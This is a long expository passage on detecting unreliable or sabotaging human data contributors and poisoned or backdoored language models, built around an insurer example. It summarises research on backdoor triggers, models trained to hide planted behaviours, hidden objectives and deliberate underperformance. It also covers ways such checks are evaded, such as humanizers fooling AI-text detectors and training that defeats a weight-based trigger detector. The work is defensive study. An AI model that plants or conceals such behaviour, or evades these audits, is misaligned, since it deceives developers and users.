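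A single wrong answer is weak evidence of sabotage, because honest examiners also make mistakes. If everyone gets 5% of answers wrong by accident, the saboteur gets nearly 10% wrong in total. The table shows what happens if the insurer dismisses everyone who reaches a certain number of wrong answers.

| Gold questions | Wrong answers that lead to dismissal | Honest examiners dismissed | Saboteurs dismissed |
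|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 or more | 8% | 31% |
| 200 | 15 or more | 8% | 89% |

An expert who writes three long answers a day would need about three months to answer 200 gold questions, and the insurer would be paying for answers it already had.

A saboteur with a narrow aim is harder still to catch. If she falsifies only claims that name a certain repair firm, and one claim in 200 does, there is a 90% chance that none of 20 randomly chosen gold questions will mention the firm. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) describes workers who answer the first few tasks accurately and the rest at random, so a test on the first day isn't enough.

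Much expert work has no single right answer to check against. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) gives the example of translating a paragraph, which people can do equally well in different ways. The same is true of explaining why a contract clause is dangerous.

### How often contributors agree

If the insurer doesn't know the answers, it can have several people label the same files and measure how often they agree. Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers usually correct for it:

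(A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is the observed rate of agreement and C is the rate expected by chance. Cohen's kappa calculates C from how often each person uses each label, while Krippendorff's alpha uses the label frequencies of the whole group. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Suppose two examiners are each 90% accurate and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of claims: both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If half the claims should be labeled "pay", chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If 95% should be labeled "pay", each examiner uses that label for 86% of claims, chance agreement rises to 76%, and kappa falls to 0.25, even though both examiners are still 90% accurate.

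Passonneau and Carpenter warn about this effect in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, although their example exaggerates it by treating 90% accuracy as 90% agreement. They also point out that when there are only two labels, two people who always give the wrong answer agree perfectly. And when two people disagree, the score doesn't show which of them made the mistake.

### Estimating who is reliable

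In 1979, Dawid and Skene, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's errors without knowing the right answers. Their problem was that doctors recorded different things about the same patient. Many current methods for judging contributors are versions of their algorithm, which works as follows:

1. It takes the majority's label for each file as a provisional answer.
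2. It estimates each contributor's error pattern, meaning how often she gives each label when the provisional answer is "pay" and when it is "deny".
3. It uses these error patterns to recalculate how likely each answer is for every file.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, counting each file according to those probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose a senior examiner and two trainees label the same 100 claims. All three agree on 34 of them. The senior examiner disagrees with both trainees on 18, and each trainee disagrees with the other two people on 24. For simplicity, assume that half the claims deserve each label and that each person is equally accurate on both kinds of claim.

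| Stage | Senior examiner's estimated accuracy | Each trainee's estimated accuracy | Chance that the senior examiner is right when both trainees disagree with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 82% | 76% | 31% |
| After 1 update | 78% | 70% | 41% |
| After 5 updates | 77% | 64% | 51% |
| Final result | 90% | 60% | 80% |

A majority vote would overrule the senior examiner on all 18 disputed claims, but the algorithm rates her as probably right about most of them. It does so because each trainee agrees with her on 58% of claims and with the other trainee on only 52%. People who are often right tend to agree with each other, while independent mistakes match less often.

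The same calculation works as a weighted vote, in which a contributor with accuracy a has a weight equal to the natural logarithm of a / (1 − a). The senior examiner's weight is 2.20 and each trainee's is 0.41, so she outweighs the two trainees combined by 1.39. That difference corresponds to odds of four to one, which is the 80% in the table. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits this formula to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed that no other rule does better if the accuracies are known and everyone's errors are independent.

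The weight is zero at an accuracy of 0.5 and −1.39 at 0.2. The negative weight means that a vote for "pay" from someone who is right 20% of the time counts as much towards "deny" as a vote for "deny" from someone who is right 80% of the time. The insurer can therefore use the answers of a saboteur who lies consistently, once it has identified her.

A selective saboteur can gain influence from the same formula. Suppose the examiner labels every claim correctly except the one in 200 that names her repair firm. Her accuracy is 99.5%, which gives her a weight of 5.29. Two honest colleagues with 90% accuracy have a combined weight of 4.39, so she outvotes them on the claims she falsifies.

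The full algorithm can also correct for habits such as overusing one label. In an example by Passonneau and Carpenter, two out of three annotators choose a category that applies to only 20% of items. Under the model, the probability that they are right is 11%, because the category is rare and both of them often choose it by mistake.

In simulations for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid and Skene's method recovered the true label 6 to 7 percentage points more often than a majority vote when some annotators were hostile, and 3 to 3.5 points more often when none were. A simpler rule that gave annotators more weight each time they agreed with the consensus barely beat the majority vote, because mediocre annotators also reached the maximum weight.

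These simulated annotators made independent errors, and the algorithm works well under that condition. An insurer can make it more reliable by adding a few gold questions. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labelled videos, fixed the answers to a trusted set of tasks and used them to set the initial estimate of each annotator's error pattern.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the algorithm to preference comparisons, with a tie as a third possible label. They give more weight in training to comparisons where reliable contributors agree. Their measure of agreement is 1 when five equally reliable people all choose the same label, and 0.03 when they split 3–2. However, the training weight calculated from this measure never falls below one half, so an evenly split comparison still counts at least half as much as a unanimous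 one. Huang and colleagues report better results than with standard training.

### When contributors collude

The algorithm can't distinguish an honest majority from a dishonest one. The 100 claims in the example would look the same if the senior examiner were right 10% of the time, the trainees were right 40% of the time and every final answer were reversed. The algorithm arrives at the original estimates because it starts from the majority vote. If most contributors tell the same lies, it starts from those lies and treats the honest contributors as unreliable.

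In a small group, two people may be enough to defeat this method by colluding. If the two trainees secretly copied each other, they would never disagree, and the algorithm would rate both as always right. Passonneau and Carpenter found no evidence of hostile labelling in any dataset they had collected by 2014, but successful collusion would look like unusually good work.

Jagabathula and colleagues look for people whose labels are unusual. For each file on which people disagree, one version of their method divides one penalty point among everyone who chose "pay" and another among everyone who chose "deny". If nine people choose "pay" and one chooses "deny", the nine get a ninth of a point each and the tenth gets a full point. The method flags people with a high average penalty. On five real datasets, using their methods to remove up to ten workers improved the accuracy of the final labels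 by 9.8% on average.

Sophisticated saboteurs can defeat this version, so Jagabathula and colleagues propose a second one that resists them better. When people disagree, it gives a full penalty point to one person on each side, and it spreads the points as evenly as it can. But they also prove that, whatever method of this kind is used, k saboteurs can choose their labels so that nobody can distinguish them from k of the honest workers, even if every honest worker is always right. If two of the insurer's four flood specialists are honest and the other two give the opposite labels, the labels don't show which pair is honest.

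Kleindessner and Awasthi's *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* allows for almost half of the workers colluding perfectly. Steinhardt and colleagues show that even a minority of reliable workers is enough if the manager personally rates a few items.

Suppose 20 of 100 raters are reliable. They largely agree with each other, so they form a cluster of about 20 people with similar ratings. The saboteurs can form clusters of that size too, but 100 raters can form at most five. The manager rates some randomly chosen items and picks the cluster that best matches those ratings. Without the manager's ratings, saboteurs could copy the reliable group's exact pattern of ratings but apply it to different items, and the manager couldn't tell from the data which group was reliable.

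The number of items the manager has to rate depends on the accuracy required and how rare good items are, but hardly at all on the size of the dataset. For the raters, though, the guarantee is far from practical. With α as the reliable share of raters, β as the share of items the manager wants to select and ε as the tolerated loss of quality, each person has to rate a number of items proportional to

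1 / (βα³ε⁴).

If half the raters are reliable, the manager wants the best half of the items, and the tolerated loss is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula gives 160,000 ratings from each rater, before multiplying by an unknown constant. Steinhardt and colleagues say the formula probably overestimates the number needed. An insurer with four flood specialists may benefit more from having one trusted person check a few flood claims than from a better way of counting votes.

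### When honest experts disagree

Someone who often disagrees with the group may simply be working on difficult cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models, 165 crowd workers and three PhD students (the researchers themselves). When the students disagreed about a text, the models and the crowd workers tended to disagree too. Clearer instructions increased agreement among the students and between the students and the models, so some apparent errors came from vague instructions.

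A person may not even agree with her own earlier answers. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) reports that when an expert reader annotated the same text again months later, most of the boundaries she drew between segments stayed the same, but many of the labels changed. An examiner who contradicts her own earlier decision on a borderline claim may therefore be honest.

Experts can settle some disagreements by talking. *Beyond Agreement* (2025) describes a project in which experts reviewed labels that a group of language models had disputed. Discussion raised their chance-corrected agreement from 0.49 to 0.85. Discussion helps most when someone can explain what the others missed, but a saboteur could use it to persuade her colleagues of a false answer.

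Comparing answers is least useful when only one person knows the right answer. The examiner who noticed rot behind the kitchen cupboards would get a full penalty point under Jagabathula and colleagues' first method, and Dawid and Skene's algorithm would lower her estimated accuracy. If she kept noticing things her colleagues missed, the insurer might dismiss its best examiner. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between language models to choose which texts people should review. An insurer could treat disagreement between examiners the same way, and ask the one who disagreed what she saw before deciding she was wrong.

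Comparison also reveals little about withholding. If none of the examiners mentions the invoice numbers, their guides will agree.

### Paying for informative answers

A developer can try to make honesty pay better instead of looking for dishonest contributors afterwards. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models this as a contract in which the annotator chooses what quality of work to provide. It assumes only that people who aren't monitored will save effort, not that they have bad intentions. The difficulty is measuring quality when nobody knows the right answer.

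Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that reward a contributor for how much her answers reveal about other people's. One of these rules, correlated agreement, pays a bonus if the contributor and a colleague give the same label to the same file. It deducts the same amount if her label for one file matches the colleague's label for a different file.

Suppose again that 95% of claims deserve "pay" and that honest examiners are 90% accurate. The table compares an honest examiner with a lazy one who labels everything "pay", each paired with an honest colleague.

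| | Labels match on the same file | Labels match on different files | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest examiner | 82% | 76% | 0.06 |
| Always "pay" | 86% | 86% | 0 |

If the insurer paid only for agreement, the lazy examiner would earn more than the honest one. The deduction removes this advantage because the lazy examiner's labels don't depend on what is in each file.

This scoring method doesn't stop people from agreeing on an arbitrary rule. If all the examiners label a claim "pay" when its number is even and "deny" when it is odd, their labels always match on the same file and match half the time on different files. That earns them 0.5 each, about eight times as much as honest work. Chatbots make this kind of coordination easy because contributors who have never met can copy answers from the same model.

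*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the rule to deal with this. The buyer also has a chatbot label the files, and compares contributors only across files to which the chatbot gave the same label. Contributors who copied that chatbot exactly would match each other as often on different files as on the same file, so they would earn nothing.

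The researchers tested this on 10,461 preference comparisons, each judged by two ordinary contributors and two experts. They replaced some contributors with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. They then measured how often a randomly chosen real contributor scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat, where 50% is no better than chance.

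| Method | Average | Result that 90% of trials exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 65% | 40% |
| Dawid and Skene's algorithm | 68% | 41% |
| Correlated agreement | 70% | 43% |
| Correlated agreement adjusted for the chatbot | 85% | 77% |

In their worst trials, the older methods rated cheats above real contributors more than half the time. They did well when few people copied a chatbot. Dawid and Skene's algorithm often did better than the new method when all the cheats either answered at random or always gave the most common answer.

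The new method assumes that attentive people agree with each other in ways that the chatbot's answers don't explain. This assumption held in this 2025 study, whose strongest model was GPT-4. But Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. If this is also true of preference comparisons, adjusting for the chatbot could also remove much of the evidence of human effort.

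Zhang and colleagues also mainly study people who avoid work. A saboteur may instead work out the right answer and then decide when to change it. The researchers conclude that catching saboteurs may require checking many answers against the truth.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed a different payment rule in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many of the others will give each answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. Its score is

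log(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. People also earn something for accurate predictions.

Suppose a large group of examiners looks at a suspicious claim. On average, they predict that 15% will call it fraud, but 30% do. "Fraud" scores log(0.30/0.15) = 0.69, while "honest" scores log(0.70/0.85) = −0.19. The minority who answered "fraud" earn more, which wouldn't happen if examiners were paid for agreeing with each other.

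The rule encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own impression as evidence of what others think. An examiner who sees signs of fraud expects more colleagues to see them than an examiner who sees none would. To her, "fraud" is therefore the answer most likely to be more common than the group predicts. In theory, telling the truth is her best choice if the group is large and everyone else is honest.

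This still doesn't help the only person who knows the answer. If one examiner in 100 recognises the invoice numbers and the group predicts that 2% will say "fraud", her answer scores log(0.01/0.02) = −0.69, and she would have scored higher by hiding what she knew.

### Do these payments change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed more than 2,000 academic psychologists about questionable research practices. They told one group that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as judged by the Bayesian truth serum. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the control group. This suggests that the incentive made people more honest, though it could have worked just by convincing them that someone could detect a lie.

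In the online experiment reported in *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), people repeatedly played a game with peer prediction payments and learned to coordinate on answers that contained no information. Without those payments, most players told the truth. Honesty took no extra effort in this game, so the payments had little to improve. They might help more with work like legal analysis, where writing a careful answer takes much more effort than pasting in a chatbot's.

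In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) are sceptical of relying on money at all. They cite a classic experiment in which preschool children who were promised a reward for drawing later drew less in their free time than children who were promised nothing. They want developers to design tasks that people find worth doing, instead of policing AI use. This may work better for volunteers who write reference articles than for an examiner who expects the finished system to replace her.

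### Recognising AI-written answers

A developer can also analyse the text of written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, 28 mentioned a typical AI writing style and 28 mentioned very fast work. Only five had used detection software.

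The best detectors now rarely mistake human writing for AI writing, at least in ordinary English text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a detector called Pangram flagged two of 20,100 web pages from before AI text was common. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 texts by people and 200 by recent AI models, but a true error rate of 1% could easily go unnoticed in samples that small.

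Editing makes AI writing much harder to detect. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested both detectors on 642 research abstracts and on versions that an AI model had reworded or written from scratch. They then ran the texts through a "humanizer", a tool that disguises AI writing.

| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
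| Originals from 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Originals from 2023–2025 | 15% | 9% |
| Originals that AI had reworded | 64–80% | 38–49% |
| Abstracts that AI wrote from the article | 97% | 84–85% |
| AI versions of all kinds after disguise | 2–3% | 4% |

A contributor who pastes in a chatbot's answer is likely to be caught, but one who takes a few more seconds to run it through a humanizer will probably escape. Someone who writes their own answer and asks a chatbot to improve the English is much more likely to be flagged than someone who uses a humanizer. Karr and colleagues use rewording by a model as a stand-in for this light editing, but their instructions did not limit how much the model could change, so detectors might flag real grammar corrections less often.

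The figures for recent original abstracts are hard to interpret because some of the researchers probably used AI. Pangram flagged 27% of the recent theology abstracts but only 2% of the recent chemistry abstracts. Abstracts with long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, so lawyers and social workers might be falsely accused of using AI more often than engineers.

Even a low error rate adds up when people submit a lot of work. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of answers, independently of each other, 39% of honest contributors will have at least one flag after 100 answers. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found this pattern among applicants who submitted several essays. When the researchers also counted texts that GPTZero labeled "mixed" and accepted lower-confidence verdicts, the rate of false accusations per essay rose roughly tenfold.

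The choice of detector also matters. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Pangram first of seven detectors, ahead of GPTZero. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written, and GPTZero classified 108 of them as human. Pangram is weaker in languages other than English. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, it detected 71% of the AI-written texts in those languages.

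A detector also can't determine whose knowledge an answer contains, so it might flag a lawyer who adds her own judgment to a chatbot's draft and miss one who rewords a chatbot's analysis. Karr and colleagues recommend also looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation of the work. Preference comparisons provide no text to examine, so a developer has only the pattern of choices and perhaps the time each one took.

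## Detecting corrupted examples in data and in trained models

A developer can also look for bad examples without knowing who supplied them. It may have no other option if it bought a finished dataset or downloaded a model that someone else trained. Some methods examine the data, while others examine the trained model for signs of what it learned from the data.

### Searching for wrong labels

Most searches for wrong labels train a model on the suspect data and then check the probability it gives each label. The loss for a claim is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.1 if the insurer's model gives the claim's label a probability of 90%, and 3.0 if the model gives it only 5%. Someone then rechecks the claims with the highest losses.

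A large network eventually memorises wrong labels along with right ones, so the loss on mislabelled examples falls too. Developers can therefore average each example's loss over all of training, including the early stage when the network has mostly learned general patterns. They can also use cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and judges each part with a model trained only on the others.

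Confident learning, one of two prominent methods that *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes, uses cross-validation and allows for the model being more confident about some labels than others. Suppose the model gives "pay" an average probability of 90% on files labelled "pay", and "deny" an average of 60% on files labelled "deny". If it gives "deny" 70% on a file labelled "pay", the method counts the label as a probable error, because 70% is above the 60% average for "deny". If it gives "pay" 70% on a file labelled "deny", the method doesn't count an error, because 70% is below the 90% average for "pay".

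*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared 25 versions of searches for wrong labels. Each one flagged exactly as many examples as there were wrong labels, so a perfect search would have found every error with no false alarms.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Errors that the best search missed |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, errors added at random | 20% | 7% |
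| The same photographs, one set of human labels | 9% | 23% |
| The same photographs, a worse set of human labels | 40% | 13% |
| Pictures of clothing, real errors | 38% | 28% |
| Pictures of food, real errors | 19% | 33% |

Because of the test's design, the last column is also the share of flags that were false alarms. The most reliable search overall averaged the model's probabilities over training, then compared the assigned label's average with that of the most probable other label. Confident learning missed more errors than the best search on all four sets of real errors.

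Real errors are harder to find than random ones partly because people confuse things that look alike. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found a similar gap for labels that mark where objects are in a photograph. One search method there scored only 24–36% on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right.

### Poisoned examples that form a group

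A trigger can defeat a search based on loss. Once a model has learned to predict "pay" whenever a certain repair firm's name appears, it gives the saboteur's false labels a high probability, so their loss is low and they look like some of the best labels in the dataset.

Researchers therefore also look at a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes an example. Two files may both end in "pay" but produce different activations if the model relied on the policy in one and on the firm's name in the other. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) credits Tran and colleagues with introducing one such method, spectral signatures, which they showed to be effective on image classifiers. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) applies it to medical images as follows:

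1. It collects the activations for all examples with the same label and subtracts their average.
2. It finds the direction along which they vary most.
3. It scores each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction.

The highest scores are the most suspicious. This is the search for excess variance that theorists use against a saboteur whose files all lie in the same direction, and it works only if the poison adds enough variance to notice. If a share ε of the examples lies D spreads away from the rest, the variance in that direction is

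1 + ε(1 − ε)D²

times the normal amount. With D = 5, poisoning 5% of the examples more than doubles the variance, but poisoning 0.1% raises it by only 2.5%. Ordinary differences, such as the one between flood claims and fire claims, could easily hide an increase that small. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks* adds that code varies more than images do, so the poison may not lie along a single direction at all.

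Activation clustering, a related method, splits the examples with each label into two groups and flags the smaller one as suspicious. But it always produces two groups, even when the data is clean. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering* therefore ignores the smaller group if it contains more than 35% of the examples, and warns that clean data still causes some false alarms.

*GradSentry* (2026) filters examples before a language model is fine-tuned on them. It uses each example's gradient, which shows how training on that example would change the model's weights. Clean examples mostly change the weights in directions that pretraining has already established. A poisoned example has to teach both the ordinary task and the trigger, so its gradient is spread over more directions. A wrong answer without a trigger has no second task to teach, so this filter might well miss it.

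### A million examples, 250 of them poisoned

When poison is rare, even an accurate filter mostly flags clean examples. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger. Suppose a dataset of a million examples contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the clean examples. It would flag about 238 poisoned examples and nearly 10,000 clean ones, so only about 2.3% of the flagged examples would be poisoned. It would also miss about a dozen poisoned examples.

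| Dataset | Clean examples flagged by mistake | Poisoned examples caught | Poisoned share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 examples, 250 poisoned | 1%, or about 10,000 | 238 | 2.3% |
| The same dataset, better filter | 0.01%, or about 100 | 238 | 70% |
| 5,000 examples, 50 poisoned | 1%, or about 50 | 48 | 49% |

The last row is closer to a specialised fine-tuning set, where the filter is far more useful. An insurer could read 100 flagged files in a few days, but reading 10,200 at five minutes each would take about 850 hours.

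The developer could also delete everything the filter flags without reading it. In the large dataset, that would leave a dozen poisoned examples, probably too few to matter, since 100 failed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. An attacker who knew about the filter could supply 5,000 examples so that 250 get through, although a group that large might be easier to spot.

A filter that looks for unusual examples will tend to flag unusual claims, so deleting 1% of the clean data can remove a much larger share of the exceptions. If 50,000 of the million examples are exceptions and they account for half of the false alarms, the developer loses a tenth of its exceptions.

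### Tracing a bad answer back to its examples

Sometimes the first sign of trouble is a bad answer from the finished model. The developer would then like to know which training examples caused it. It could retrain the model without each example in turn, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out that this usually takes too much computing. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

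I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here, z is a training example, z′ is the answer to trace, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z would change if each of the model's weights increased slightly, and ∇L(z′) does the same for the answer. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts ∇L(z) into an estimate of how much the example shifts each weight, which is small for weights that the rest of the data tightly constrains. The raised T means that the formula multiplies these estimated shifts by the entries of ∇L(z′) and adds up the results. Dividing I by the number of training examples gives the estimated change in the loss on z′ if z had not been in the data.

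In the earlier kitchen example, five examiners report repair costs of 10, 10, 11, 12 and 17 (in thousands of dollars), and the "model" is their average, 12. The next kitchen costs 8 to repair. With half the squared error as the loss, H is 1 and each gradient is the average minus the report or bill, so the report of 17 has a gradient of −5 and the new bill has a gradient of 4. Their product is −20, and dividing by the number of reports, five, gives −4.

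| Report removed | Estimated change in loss on the new bill | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.6 | +2.1 |
| 11 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 | −4.0 | −4.2 |

The formula correctly identifies the exaggerated report as the most harmful. To find the training examples behind a language model's bad answer, the developer can use that answer as z′ and look for the examples with the highest positive scores, because removing those should make the answer less likely.

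Nobody can calculate H exactly for a large model, because with 13 billion weights it would have about 1.7 × 10²⁰ entries. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three shortcuts, one that ignores H and two that approximate it. All three still need a gradient for every training example they compare, so searching a model's entire pretraining data would take roughly as much computing as training it again. Sindlinger and colleagues searched samples of about five million sentences. Their study of small models used 1,730 GPU hours, including failed runs. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used about 5,700 hours just for retraining models to check its influence scores. Searching a few thousand fine-tuning examples from paid experts would take much less computing.

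Sindlinger and colleagues also tested whether the scores identify the right examples. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same text without a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For questions that only the first model got right, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained that pattern or fact.

For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern. The figure was only 30% for words like "himself" and "herself", although an ordinary keyword search found them every time. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris but not France. Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents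 that supported a fact reached the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

A model's false answer may not come from any single training example. When the researchers took one collection and removed the sentences linking the two halves of each fact, the model's accuracy on those facts fell only from 18.8% to 15.1%. Most of what it could answer evidently didn't depend on those sentences. So an insurer that deleted an examiner's false statements about frost damage from its training data might find that the model still repeats them.

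Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence scores could lead to unwarranted blame. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) mentions the further risk that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report only the one that supports their claim. Although a high score is weak grounds for dismissing an examiner, it is a good reason to read her file.

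### Records of who supplied what

Records of who supplied each example, like those Ekelhart and colleagues propose, can make a weak filter much more useful. Suppose the million examples came from 1,000 contributors, each of whom wrote 1,000, and one contributor wrote all 250 poisoned examples. The filter flags about ten examples from each honest contributor and about 245 from her, so reviewers can see whom to check first without reading all 10,200 flagged examples.

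This advantage shrinks if several people share the poisoning. If 50 saboteurs each supply five poisoned examples, they get about 15 flags apiece. Roughly 8% of honest contributors, or nearly 80 people, get at least that many by chance. An honest specialist in rare claims could also get many flags because her files are unusual.

Records help most once someone has confirmed that a file is false. The insurer can then read everything else from the same account and find out which reviewers approved it. It can also identify every dataset and model that used the files and decide which models to retrain. Without records, it can only search for files that resemble the false one, and may miss others that the same person wrote about a different subject.

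A record identifies an account, though, and contractors can share or sell accounts. Even if the account's owner was using it, the record can't show whether she lied or misread the policy.

### Auditing a model for planted behaviour

If the data is unavailable or too large to check, the developer can test the trained model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that checks both the data and the model. It reads individual examples and summaries of the whole fine-tuning set, and asks the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning. It can also run a standard test of 330 harmful requests before it assigns a risk level. That test would probably not expose an insurer's model that approves every claim from one repair firm.

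In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent can find a planted behaviour when it isn't told what to look for. They trained 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 behaviours and not to admit to it. One version, for instance, gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, a smaller Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

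The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many different text openings for the suspect model to continue. Tools that examined the suspect model's internal activity helped less, partly because the auditor followed false leads or failed to turn a useful clue into the right guess.

How often the behaviour was found depended heavily on how the model had learned it. Half of the models had learned it from documents that described it, and for these the best tool succeeded in 83–87% of attempts. The rest had learned it from conversations that demonstrated it, which is closer to what paid experts supply. When those models had also received the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage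 points.

A more capable auditor could achieve higher rates. But ten guesses is generous, and every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the auditor would wrongly flag a clean model. The demonstrations also made up half of the training conversations in the second group, a much larger share than one contributor would normally supply.

Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training was scored. They also cite a study in which testers who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

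If the task itself triggers the poisoned behaviour, an auditor may have no unusual phrase to look for. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) studies this kind of poisoning. For example, a model might give biased answers whenever someone asks it to summarise a repair estimate, however they word the request. The auditor has to discover both the task and the bias.

### Recovering a trigger from the model

A scanner may be able to recover a trigger phrase from the trained model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that starts by giving a model only the special markers that normally surround a chat message. Poisoned models often respond with fragments of memorised training data, including the examples that planted the trigger. The scanner extracts suspicious strings from these fragments and tests how each one affects the model. A real trigger tends to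 draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much more predictable. The scanner doesn't need the exact phrase, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the planted behaviour.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to give a fixed response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also found a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code, whose output varies more than a fixed response. The tests covered models of up to 14 billion parameters.

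The scanner needs the model's files, so an insurer that rents a model over the internet can't use the scanner. It may also miss a trigger like the name of the examiner's repair firm. The triggered response is always "pay", which is also the normal answer to most claims, so the firm's name might not make the output noticeably more predictable.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from. For each token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the weight changes affect the way the model processes that token, and compares this with several clean fine-tuned models. In all 14 ordinary cases on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

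Khilar then designed attacks against the method. One penalised the telltale changes during training. The method then failed on all eight models tested, while the trigger still worked every time. That attack requires control over the training process, which a contributor who only supplies examples doesn't have. The method might therefore work better against a dishonest expert than against someone who publishes a poisoned model. However, nobody has shown that it works on models much larger than a billion parameters.

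Other methods find phrases that resemble the trigger, but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter model whose trigger contained the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method's top candidates included "deploy" and similar phrases, none of which set off the behaviour. A human auditor could still use them as clues.

A developer that can't find the trigger could watch for its effects while people use the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites monitors that read a model's internal activity. In controlled tests, they ranked a prompt that would set off a planted behaviour above a harmless one more than 99% of the time. But triggers are rare in real use, so even a very good monitor would have the same false-alarm problem as the filter for training data.

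### Why plausible wrong answers are harder to catch

Nearly all these methods look for abnormalities, such as an improbable label or a strange phrase, so they may miss an expert's wrong answer if it looks normal.

If enough of the labels on a subject are wrong in the same way, the model learns the error as the rule. Suppose nine of the ten files on the flood exclusion are wrongly labeled "pay" and one is correctly labeled "deny". A model trained on them would give "pay" a probability of about 90%, so each wrong label would have a loss of 0.1 and the right one a loss of 2.3. A search for high-loss labels would then flag the only correct file, and a developer that automatically replaces flagged labels would remove the last evidence of the right answer.

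*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that the same labelling errors recurred throughout a collection of 400,000 document images because nobody had properly defined the boundaries between the categories. As a result, a model trained on the collection was highly confident in the wrong labels.

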